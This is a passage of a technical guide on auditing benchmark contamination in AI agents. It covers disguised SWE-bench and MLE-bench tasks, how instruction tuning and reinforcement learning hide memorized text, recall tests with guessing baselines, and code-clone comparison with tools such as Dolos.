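If an agent depends on recognizing a task, disguising the task should lower the agent's score. In the MLE-bench test described earlier, Chan and colleagues removed each competition's name, all references to Kaggle and any inessential text, but GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed (8.5% against 8.4%).

Chen and colleagues went further with SchrodingerRepo, which disguises both the bug report and the code. It rewords the report, replaces names throughout the project (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorders functions and classes, and rewrites the code near the bug. After the last two changes, automated tests confirm that the code works as before and still contains the bug. Each figure below is the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three disguises.

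| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Functions and classes reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

The full disguise lowered these models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest evidence of leakage.

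These results make the MLE-bench comparison less reassuring. On the same tasks, rewording only the bug report had little or no effect on scores, while the full disguise lowered them substantially. Chan and colleagues changed only the competition descriptions, so GPT-4o could still have recognized a competition from its files and column names.

The MLE-bench result is also too imprecise to rule out a relative drop similar to those in SchrodingerRepo, where the full disguise reduced the number of tasks the four models solved by between 8% and 25%. If the two medal rates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 2.2. A loss of 2.4 points would be 28% of GPT-4o's medals.

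A disguise can also lower scores by making a task harder. `QuerySet` tells a programmer something about what the code does, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading even to someone who has never seen the project. To check for this, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The useful quantity is the extra loss on old tasks:

extra loss = (old tasks: original score − disguised score) − (new tasks: original score − disguised score)

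GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of the new tasks with or without the disguise, so its extra loss was 11.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve. But the model solved only 19 of the new tasks. On the old tasks, the disguise reduced the model's successes by 24%. The same reduction on the new tasks would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The check also covered only one of the four models.

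Even a real extra loss could come from familiarity with the projects rather than memory of the fixes. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, but it submitted the same fix both times. With the familiar names, it found the faulty code quickly, as an experienced Django developer would. New bugs from the same 12 projects would make a better control, because the model would know the code but could not have seen the fixes. If the disguise lowered scores equally on old and new bugs, familiarity with the projects would be enough to explain the loss.

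A stronger version of the MLE-bench test would rename files and columns, replace image IDs and shuffle the rows, then apply the same changes to competitions that took place after the model's training. Some competitions would still be recognizable. For example, an agent that opens the APTOS images will see photographs of retinas, and disguising them would change the task.

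## How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the signals

Researchers designed most of these tests for base models, which have only learned to predict text. But the agents that replicate papers and enter Kaggle competitions run on post-trained models, and outside auditors often lack the access to base versions that Chan and colleagues had for GPT-4o. OLMo-Detect's figures also come from instruction-tuned models, so the low AUCs that Shi and colleagues found for pretraining data may partly reflect changes from post-training.

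Post-training can hide memorized text without removing it. An auditor who overlooks this may miss a memorized solution that still improves the model's performance, even though the model can no longer recite it.

### What each stage does to a memorized passage

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and replies. A chat template, which is a fixed set of markers, shows the model where each turn begins. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the quantity that this training minimizes, for a prompt q and a reply of K tokens, as

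loss = −[log p(r₁ | q) + log p(r₂ | q, r₁) + … + log p(r_K | q, r₁, …, r_K₋₁)]

Instruction tuning, like pretraining, teaches the model to give its training text a higher probability, so the replies it trains on can leave the usual signs of memorization. But the model also learns to answer a message instead of continuing it. Given half a notebook, it may explain the code or offer to fix it.

Suppose a base model continues the invented APTOS notebook with the correct cut-offs in 40% of samples. After instruction tuning, it starts 90% of its replies with an explanation and continues the code in the other 10%. If it still gets the cut-offs right in 40% of those continuations, only 4% of all samples contain the correct cut-offs, even though the model's memorization of them is unchanged.

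Refusal training teaches a model to decline some requests, including those for long quotations from copyrighted works. Some services also filter quotations out of the model's output. Neither a refusal nor a blocked reply shows whether the model has memorized the text, so the auditor should count them separately from wrong continuations.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. This makes its outputs less varied, even on questions it has never seen. Suppose the average token probability in its answers is 0.90 for questions it has trained on and 0.70 for similar new ones. If reinforcement learning raises these averages to 0.96 and 0.94, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, even if the model has forgotten nothing.

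### Base and tuned models on the same documents

Ma and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B and its instruction-tuned version 500-token passages from nine books, then compared the next 30 tokens each model generated with the original text. They measured Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The base model's median was above 0.4 for five books, with a perfect score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It was below 0.2 for the other four, which were two obscure books and two that Project Gutenberg had added after the model's cutoff. The instruction-tuned model scored low on all nine.

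The base model received plain text and the tuned model received a chat template, so this comparison mixes the effects of tuning and format. In later tests, however, Ma and colleagues recovered much of the first five books from the tuned model, while its scores on the other four did not improve, so the memorized text had survived instruction tuning.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reproduced a good deal of the books they tested, while the instruction-tuned version scored close to the level expected without memorization. Production models can emit long memorized passages despite such training.

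Instruction tuning can also make facts harder to retrieve. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model completing text scored 0.116 higher than its instruction-tuned version did through a chat interface, and it did better on every type of fact tested. This comparison changes both the model and the format, but an auditor with access only to the chat version faces the same combination. If a chat model fails to state a paper's result, its base model may still be able to recall it.

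### Weaker signals after reinforcement learning

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tracked individual examples through post-training. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on synthetic Python programs. They counted a program as memorized if the model's continuation was within 10% of the original by edit distance and a control model's was not. The model memorized 319 programs. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the outputs.

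After RLHF, between 43% and 47% of the 319 examples still met the test. That is slightly under half, although according to the paper's abstract most memorized examples remain memorized. The rest may not have been forgotten, since a continuation whose edit distance rose from 9% to 11% would also fail the test.

The effect of reinforcement learning on memorization depended partly on the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. In a second test, the fine-tuned model reproduced invented file paths in 54.8% of its completions. That rate did not change after reinforcement learning with a strong penalty, but fell to 12.6% with a weak one. An outside auditor rarely knows which penalty a developer used, so there is no standard correction for the effect of reinforcement learning.

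Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured whether a model kept the benefit of contamination when the signs of it faded. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then trained it on questions from outside the benchmarks using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more probable.

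| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| AUC of average log-probability | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Benchmark accuracy, contaminated model | 47.23% | 45.55% |
| Benchmark accuracy, clean model | 38.41% | 40.53% |

Wang and colleagues report that the contaminated model kept an advantage of 7.14 percentage points, but they compare it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model that also went through GRPO, the advantage is 5.02 points, down from 8.82. The contaminated model therefore kept more than half its advantage, while detection became much harder. After 156 training steps, few by the standards of current reasoning models, detection using average log-probability was close to chance.

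Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO hides contamination mainly because of clipping, which limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. GRPO lowered the AUC of average log-probability by 14.2 points out of 100 with clipping and by 2.2 without it. Four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, so training on other data does not by itself explain the drop. Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which clipping lets the probabilities of correct answers to unseen questions catch up with those for seen questions. They assume that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions themselves, which it did not in the main experiment, so their explanation only partly accounts for that result.

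Contamination can be hard to detect even without later reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions and worked reasoning, average accuracy rose by 3 to 12 points, but LiRA's average AUC was only 0.59. The detectors had to score newly generated answers because the training answers would normally be secret. An auditor of a paper or notebook has the original text, so detection may work better in that case. These results also concern fine-tuning data, and GRPO could affect traces from pretraining differently.

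### Completing part of a question

Reinforcement learning can also make models produce answers they have memorized. Researchers had noticed that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) suspected that the models had memorized the problems in pretraining.

One test gave each model the first 60% of a problem, without a chat template, and checked whether the model supplied the exact remainder. It also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer, which should be very difficult to produce when much of the problem is missing. LiveMathBench, a collection from May 2025, served as a comparison because it appeared after Qwen2.5's release.

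| Model and problems | Exact remainder | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 1.0% |

The two comparisons are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorized many of the problems, since neither easy wording nor general mathematical skill would explain both. The rest of a problem was easier to guess when the prompt contained 80% of it, and in that setting the model completed 5% of LiveMathBench and 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a recent mathematics contest.

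Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, but random ones gave no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by making the model retrieve answers it had memorized. The arithmetic problems also differed from MATH-500 in style and used a different reward formula, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the partial-question test.

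Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the format. The base Qwen models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, and they learned to use the template during reinforcement learning. An auditor who tested the base model only in chat format could therefore mistake a formatting problem for a lack of memorization.

For a Kaggle competition, an auditor could give the model the description up to the point where it states the evaluation metric or an unusual rule, then check whether the continuation contains those details. The auditor could repeat the test on newer competitions to estimate how often a model guesses such details correctly.

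### When benchmark tasks become training problems

When developers turn finished Kaggle competitions into reinforcement learning problems, the competition page becomes the prompt and the reward depends on the model's submission. Training reinforces whatever worked in the model's own attempts, so the model can learn a winning strategy without seeing the winner's post. Tests for memorization of the post could then find nothing, even though a benchmark that includes the competition is contaminated.

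Prompts used in reinforcement learning may leave little recoverable text. Pappu and colleagues trained Gemini Nano-1 for 70 passes with a weak KL penalty, and it memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. Data used only to train the reward model was also hard to recover. The final model memorized 0.9% of these examples, compared with 17.6% when the researchers fine-tuned a model on them directly. Two Gemma models that learned directly from preference data, without a reward model, had memorization rates of 18.2% and 19.5%, though the comparison with Gemini Nano-1 is rough because the models differ.

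Even so, models can memorize the prompts used in reinforcement learning. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning model whose training problems are public, produced some of those problems word for word. Many of the problems were also more probable under this model than under the Qwen2.5 base model it was trained from, and for some the probability rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised the researchers, because the training objective rewards answers and does not directly raise the probability of the questions.

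The rise could come from training on the same kind of text, as with the unseen arXiv papers in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. An auditor would need the same before-and-after figures for similar problems the developer did not use.

Barbero and colleagues also found that string matching missed at least nine tenths of the post-training data they could recover from OLMo 2. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice question and its solution but changed some of the wrong options. The edit similarity was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.90, while the similarity in meaning was 0.99. The researchers count reproduced templates and patterns as memorization, as well as specific content, so some of the additional matches found by comparing meaning may show only that the model learned a type of question.

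Training on benchmark questions during reinforcement learning doesn't always raise scores. Wang and colleagues added benchmark questions to a short GRPO run but not to the earlier fine-tuning. Qwen's average accuracy was 39.72%, compared with 40.53% when the run used only clean questions. A Llama model averaged 37.59% with the benchmark questions and 35.37% without them. Longer training might have a larger effect, especially on Kaggle tasks, where a single successful strategy can win a medal.

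### The Self-Critique detector

Self-Critique is a detector that Tao and colleagues designed for exposure during reinforcement learning. It tests whether a model can depart from its first solution when asked. The model answers a problem with greedy decoding, then receives the problem again with that answer and a request for a different solution. For each token in both answers, the auditor calculates the entropy

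Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum covers every possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads probability over more options. The detector compares the two sequences of entropies, E₁ and E₂:

score = cosine similarity of E₁ and E₂ × (shorter length / longer length)

The method pads the shorter sequence with zeros to match the longer one. A high score means that the model was certain and uncertain at the same points both times. Tao and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model trained on the problem.

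For example, suppose the first answer has four tokens with entropies 0, 2, 0 and 1. A second answer with the same entropies scores 1. A five-token answer with entropies 2, 1, 0, 0 and 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to the first, and the length correction reduces its score to 0.24.

Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique by adding known mathematics and logic problems to reinforcement learning data. Its average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while perplexity had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53. The two mathematics sets had only about 15 members and 15 non-members each, so an AUC of 0.72 on one of them has a standard error of about 0.09. Shi and colleagues found that Self-Critique had an average AUC of only 0.47 on OLMo 2's post-training data.

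Self-Critique is less reliable when a model may have already seen the questions in pretraining. Tao and colleagues ran another test on GSM8K, which many models have seen in pretraining. The method did much better on the questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, but no better on a random subset of the same size. It is likely to have the same problem with old Kaggle competitions.

The method needs at least a few token probabilities at each step, although the top three worked almost as well as the top 50. It could also flag a problem just because it has only one sensible solution. An auditor could ask the model for two different plans for a competition and compare the scores with those for new competitions, but nobody has shown that this works for long machine learning tasks.

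### Testing the right model

If the developer has released the base model, the auditor should test it first, using plain text without a chat template. It should be the exact model that the audited model was built from, since two models with similar names may have different training data. A positive result then also shows that the audited model was exposed to the document, because its training includes the base model's training.

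The auditor should next run the same passages through the tuned model with its official chat template. For a completion probe, the auditor can ask the model to continue the text without comment. For a probability score, the auditor can place the document in the model's reply, since instruction tuning trains the model to predict replies. It makes sense to score the plain text too, and to compare each result with comparison documents in the same format. Testing both models in both formats helps separate the effect of the weights from that of the template.

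| Base model | Tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the passage | Recalls the passage | The memory survived post-training |
| Recalls the passage | Does not | Post-training hid or weakened the memory |
| Does not | Recalls the passage | Exposure after the base model, or a prompt that suits the tuned model better |
| Does not | Does not | Too little memorization to detect, or no exposure |

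Some developers release checkpoints from between training stages, and comparing these can show where a signal appeared or faded. Meeus and colleagues compared OLMo 3 checkpoints, and also compared StarCoderBase with StarCoder, a version trained further on Python. The same comparison works for a model before and after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, as long as the auditor scores unseen comparison documents at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues call on developers to release more checkpoints for this reason.

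The auditor should state which model each finding covers and include the chat template and any system prompt. If the base model recalls the winning APTOS post and the tuned model refuses or gives a different answer, the auditor can conclude that pretraining included the post or a close copy, but not that the agent recalled the post during the competition or that a later version of the model would behave the same way.

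## Asking for a paper's results, settings and winning methods

A model that cannot recite a paper may still state its main result correctly. A method section's text usually appears only in copies of the paper, but later papers, blog posts and leaderboards restate the main result. Winning Kaggle techniques spread the same way, through readers' notes and later solutions. Memorizing these facts can affect a benchmark score more than memorizing the wording, because an agent that has memorized the winning settings can skip the experiments that led to them.

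The simplest test is to ask the model for a paper's results, settings or winning methods, but a model that answers correctly may have learned the fact from a later paper that cites the original. The hard part is deciding which answers the model could have worked out without seeing the paper, since current models are fairly good at predicting how experiments turn out.

### Writing and scoring the questions

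The auditor starts by listing facts that have one short, checkable answer. For a paper, these might be an entry in a results table, the learning rate, the number of training steps, or the component that mattered most in the ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method one at a time). For a competition, they might be the winner's network, image size, final score and decisive trick. *AgentGA* says a model may also have learned feature-engineering recipes and discussions of leaks (flaws in the data that give away answers) from Kaggle.

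It is best to write the list before seeing any answers, and to leave the correct answer out of each question. "What image size did the winner use?" is better than "Did the winner use 512-pixel images?", because a model may answer yes to the second just because the wording suggests it.

The auditor then asks each question in a new session with no browsing, code or files. The prompt can require an answer or allow "unknown". Requiring an answer brings out weakly memorized facts along with many guesses, so the auditor needs a good estimate of how often guesses are right. Allowing "unknown" removes many guesses but also hides weakly memorized facts. Running both versions on the same questions shows how much the choice affects the results.

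A test that asks for numbers needs a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct. Replication benchmarks have to allow for random variation between runs, but a recall test can be much stricter because a memorized number should match exactly. For example, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, asks agents to reproduce one method's accuracy of 79.42%. If an informed reader were equally likely to guess any value between 70% and 90%, the guess would have about a 10% chance of falling within one percentage point, but only a 0.05% chance of matching to both decimal places.

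If the questions cover several metrics, a single tolerance will be too loose for some and too strict for others. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well models predict experiments' scores, divides each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the same run. An auditor could similarly divide each error by the typical gap between methods' scores in a paper's results table.

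### A baseline without computation

Most existing tests of this kind come from outside machine learning. *ReplicationBench* has 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers. In its no-computation baseline, the model has no tools for running code and must submit its best guess for every task. The answers are numbers, graded within tolerances that the papers' authors helped set. The next table compares the scores of these guesses with those of agents that could run code.

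| Model | Correct without computation | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 22% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 19% |
| o3 | 8.3% | 16% |

The researchers conclude that leakage is not a concern in their setup. That is reasonable for GPT-5, but the baselines for o3 and o4-mini are more than half of the agents' scores. An auditor can't simply subtract the baseline from the agent's score, because the agent may have properly computed some answers that the model could also have guessed.

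The researchers call the baseline figures memorization rates, although the figures also include good guesses. In one task, the model must give the number of stars in a filtered catalogue, 864,268, which is almost impossible to guess. In another, it must give the masses at which black-hole mergers are most common, and a model trained on other papers on the subject might come close. The baseline can also miss contamination, and the researchers warn that it is not a strict upper bound. For instance, a model might be unable to state a result but still have memorized the choice of method that leads to it.

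### Recall of published effect sizes

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 published studies, none of them in machine learning. They gave the model a paper's reference and one of its claims, then asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper had found, the direction of the effect, the main test statistic and how confident it was. They also told it not to guess. They compared the answers with the published effects using Cohen's d, a measure in which 1 means that two groups' averages differ by one standard deviation.

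The model labeled 14 of the 180 papers as familiar. None of its effect sizes fell within 0.20 of the published value. When it had the data and could run code, it came within 0.05 for 24% of the studies for which it produced an estimate. Direct recall of effect sizes therefore probably explains little of its success.

Oddly, though, the model missed all 14 even at the looser tolerance. If published effects were spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who always answered 0.5 would be within 0.20 of the published value 40% of the time, and would miss all 14 less than once in a thousand attempts. The model may have left many of the numbers blank. The prompt also asked for the test statistic, degrees of freedom and sample size instead of d, so a model that remembered only that an effect was large had no way to report that. A second version of the test that required an estimate of d would help to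 distinguish missing knowledge from caution.

### Identifying a paper from its code and data

Another kind of test measures whether a model can identify the paper behind a task. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from the code and data of 54 social science papers and asked two coding agents for each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got all four right for six of the 54 papers (11.1%). Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got all four right for none and answered "unknown" for 92.6% of the authors, journals and years.

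Exact titles and correct authors are much stronger evidence of memorization than correct years and journals, because they are much harder to guess. Claude Code gave the exact title for 18.5% of the papers and the correct authors for 20.4%. It gave the correct year for 48.1%, but dates in the data can reveal the year. It gave the correct journal for 27.8%, but that was easier to guess because most of the search for papers had focused on *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals. For the six papers with all four details correct, the model very likely memorized at least the reference, unless the researchers missed a clue in the files.

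Alizadeh and colleagues argue that the low overall rate makes widespread memorization unlikely, but a model could fail to recognize a paper from its code and still know its findings. Their comparison by date is more relevant because it compares the scores themselves. Claude Code solved 93.3% of the tasks from papers published before its training cutoff and 96.2% of those from later papers, so it showed no sign of an advantage on papers it could have seen.

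The researchers also removed titles and authors' names from the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents rerun published code. Both agents had solved every task before the removal. Afterwards, Claude Code solved 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had been retrieving answers, but most of Codex's drop came from tasks where its code failed to run or produce the expected output (16.7%, up from zero). Either Codex had previously answered such tasks from memory, or the removal had made the code harder to run. A useful check would be to replace the real titles and names with false ones of the same length and format, which would change the files as little as possible.

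Tasks with missing data or code could also be used to test recall. The researchers' own benchmark has ten such tasks, for which the right response was to say that the result could not be reproduced. Without a copy of the paper, both agents always did so. With the PDF, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% because it sometimes took the expected number from the text. An agent that gave the published number without having the PDF would almost certainly be recalling it.

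*EconCausal* (2025) tested whether models answer better when they recognize a paper. It gave 19 models the context, treatment and outcome of 68 economics and finance studies and asked them to name the source. Closed models gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 22.7% of the studies on average, and open models for 0.6%. The models were not consistently better at predicting the direction of an effect when they could name the paper. But with only 68 studies, each model's correlation between naming the paper and predicting correctly has a margin of error of about 0.24, so the test could miss a modest link. The researchers also point out that a model may recall a finding without being able to name its source.

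### Machine learning papers

The largest of these tests does concern machine learning. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 popular papers and asked for each paper's research problem, method and findings. They removed any subtitle after a colon, because subtitles often describe the method. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a summary of the paper.

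The average score was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for papers from December. Papers are unlikely to have become so much harder to predict in one month, so most of the drop is probably because the model's training data ended around then. This is good evidence that the model had memorized the main content of many earlier papers. But the papers were all top selections from a daily list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and research, and a model may know much less about ordinary papers.

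Wen and colleagues counted a score of 80 or more as recall and excluded any paper on which at least one of five models reached it. On the 87 test papers they kept, Claude Opus 5 averaged 22.7, which gives a rough idea of how much it can infer from a short title. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.5 on the same papers. It may have declined to answer when it was unsure, so one model's guessing level can't be used to estimate another's.

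RECLAIM has no recall test. Salunkhe and colleagues list contamination among its limitations, because all the agents are newer than the papers and may have trained on the released code. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained weights, and the best result for papers without released code was 15%. We can infer little about contamination from this gap, because running released code is much easier than rewriting it.

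The benchmark would make a good source of questions, though. For each paper, it specifies one experiment, a metric and the published value. An auditor could describe the experiment and ask the model for the value without showing it the paper. PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 papers from another machine learning conference, would need more preparation because it grades work against detailed rubrics instead of one published value.

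### Winning methods on Kaggle

No published test appears to ask models directly how people won past Kaggle competitions. *MLE-STAR* (2025) compares an agent's finished solutions with top discussion posts, which tests for reuse. Brilliantov and colleagues studied single replies, which are closer to a no-computation baseline, but these test whether a model can write a complete solution, not whether it can recall the winning method.

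One direct test is to give the model a competition's name and ask what distinguished the winning solution. The main risk is that a stock answer will often be right. Many winners of image competitions combine several large networks, use extra data and add pseudo-labels, so a model that gives this answer every time will seem to know many of the winning solutions.

Comparing each answer with the winning method of a different competition helps to correct for stock answers, which can match many winners. Suppose a model describes the winning methods of 20 image competitions, and a judge finds that 12 descriptions match. The judge then compares each description with the winner of a different image competition and finds nine matches. Most of the model's success therefore comes from stock answers. If only two descriptions had matched the wrong winners, the 12 correct ones would be strong evidence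 of recall.

The level of detail also matters. For the APTOS retina competition, "pseudo-labelling" would be a weak answer and "soft pseudo-labels" a somewhat better one. An exact list of the winner's networks and image sizes would be better still, and easier to score.

### Estimating how often a guess would be right

To get a first estimate of the guessing rate, the auditor collects similar papers from the same period and checks how often the most common value would be correct. If 85% of them use the same learning rate, a model can answer 85% of the learning-rate questions correctly by always giving that value, without any information about the individual papers.

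Suppose an auditor asks a model for 20 unusual values, each from a different paper, and estimates that an informed guess would be right 5% of the time. Guessing would get one right on average, but the model gets six. By the formula for hits on rare words in a repository, the probability of guessing six or more correctly is about 0.0003.

The auditor also asks for the learning rates of 20 papers that mostly use the default, and the model gets 18 right. If a guess is right 85% of the time, the probability of getting 18 or more right by guessing is about 40%. The 18 correct answers are therefore almost no evidence of recall, unlike the six unusual values, which are strong evidence.

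The conclusion depends heavily on the guessing rate. If the true rate for the unusual values were 10%, the probability of six or more correct guesses would be 0.011, and at 15% it would be 0.07. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but twenty values from one paper would not be, because a model that correctly guessed which standard recipe the paper used could get several right at once.

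A model trained before the paper came out can only guess, so it gives a second estimate. But like an older reference model, it may be weaker than the audited model, and a model can get better at guessing without seeing more papers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues measured how much help, in bits of information, GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 needed to arrive at the central ideas of recent papers. The two share a base model, but GLM 5.3 needed only about half as much help. The auditor should therefore also ask the audited model similar questions about papers published after its own training cutoff.

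Experts who have not read the paper can provide a third estimate. If three experts answer the same 20 questions and get three of their 60 answers right, the estimated guessing rate is 5%, but three correct answers are too few to make this estimate precise. Fisher's exact test, which accounts for this uncertainty, compares the model's six out of 20 with the experts' three out of 60 and gives a probability of about 0.006, instead of the 0.0003 obtained by treating the 5% rate as exact. Experts may also guess less accurately than a model trained on far more papers than they have read. Using the highest of the three estimates is safest.

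Questions with only two possible answers need the most care. *PaperScorer* (2026) tried to predict whether ICLR, a machine learning conference, had accepted a paper. A simple statistical model based on features such as length and the number of references to figures was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. A language model with similar accuracy might be using the same clues rather than recalling the decision.

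### Telling recall from good prediction

Language models can predict some results they cannot have memorized. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight old Kaggle competitions. Five models predicted the score after each change, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual scores. In one case, adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions reduced the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

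The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. At that rate, a model would get about 16 of 20 such questions right for experiments it had never seen, so correctly stating that a component improved a method is weak evidence of recall. However, the models in this study had more information than a recall question normally provides, including the current code, its score and the proposed change. A fair guessing rate has to be measured on questions that give as much information as the recall questions do.

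Predictions of the size of a change were much less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they shared about half their variation with the actual results, while Kimi K3's had an R² of only 0.13. Accuracy also varied between competitions. Claude Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on a competition about toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds. Memory may partly explain these differences, because although the experiments were new, the models' training data could have included accounts of what worked in the original competitions.

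*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which uses 35 unpublished research ideas that other researchers had already implemented. The system being tested predicts which of two ideas will work better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models with 8 billion parameters for a similar task. An auditor could use unpublished comparisons to measure a model's skill at prediction, then check whether it does better on published comparisons of similar difficulty.

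Wen and colleagues offer a way to measure how easily a model could come up with a paper's central idea. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each answer a probability, and a second model with access to the paper selects the right answer. A selected answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, so one with probability 0.30 counts as 1.74 bits. If the selected answers add up to K bits by the time the model reaches the idea, its chance of producing the idea without help is at least 2⁻ᴷ.

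The lowest median bit count for any single model was 69.9, which corresponds to a chance of at least about 1 in 10²¹, though the true chance could be far higher. A high bit count therefore cannot show that a model that produced an idea must have remembered it, although a low one can show that the model could have guessed it.

Surprising results are the most useful for separating recall from prediction. All five models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an average improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations, and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Suppose most components in a paper's ablation add one or two points of accuracy, but one adds 9.3. A model that is predicting will probably underestimate that gain, while a model that has memorized the table can give the right figure. The auditor can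 ask about both expected and surprising results. If accuracy is high on the expected results but much lower on the surprising ones, the model is probably predicting. If accuracy is equally high on both, recall is much more likely.

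## Comparing an agent's code with the original

A model may have memorized how a competition was won without its agent using that knowledge in a particular run. An auditor can check by comparing the agent's finished code with the published solution. This doesn't require access to the model, but a close match can come from memory or from a copy the agent found while it worked, and the auditor needs a record of the run to tell which.

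### Four types of clone

Programmers call two similar pieces of code clones. In their study of functional memorization, Meeus and colleagues use a standard classification with four types. Take a function that turns a predicted decimal into a grade by counting how many cut-offs it exceeds:

```python
def grade(x, cuts):
    g = 0
    for c in cuts:
        if x > c:
            g += 1
    return g
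```

A Type I clone differs only in spacing and comments:

```python
def grade(x, cuts):
    g = 0                # start at the lowest grade

    for c in cuts:
        if x > c: g += 1
    return g
```

A Type II clone also has different names:

```python
def to_label(value, limits):
    label = 0
    for t in limits:
        if value > t:
            label += 1
    return label
```

In a Type III clone, someone has added, removed or changed statements. This one has a new first line and a different comparison:

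```python
def to_label(value, limits):
    value = max(value, 0)
    label = 0
    for t in limits:
        if value >= t:
            label += 1
    return label
```

A Type IV clone does the same job with different code. Here, a function from Python's standard library finds the value's place in the sorted list of cut-offs, which equals the number of cut-offs below it:

```python
def grade(x, cuts):
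    return bisect_left(cuts, x)
```

The later types are harder to detect and usually weaker evidence of memorization. A programmer who had never seen the original could easily write the last version, because the task determines what the function has to do.

### How Dolos compares two programs

Dolos, a plagiarism detector for source code, finds the first two types and many clones of the third. It works in five steps.

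1. It parses each file into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure.
2. It writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens that give the kind of each element, such as a loop, a comparison or a name. The conditions `x > c` and `value > t` produce the same tokens.
3. It takes every run of k consecutive tokens and converts it into a number, called a hash. Identical runs always have the same hash.
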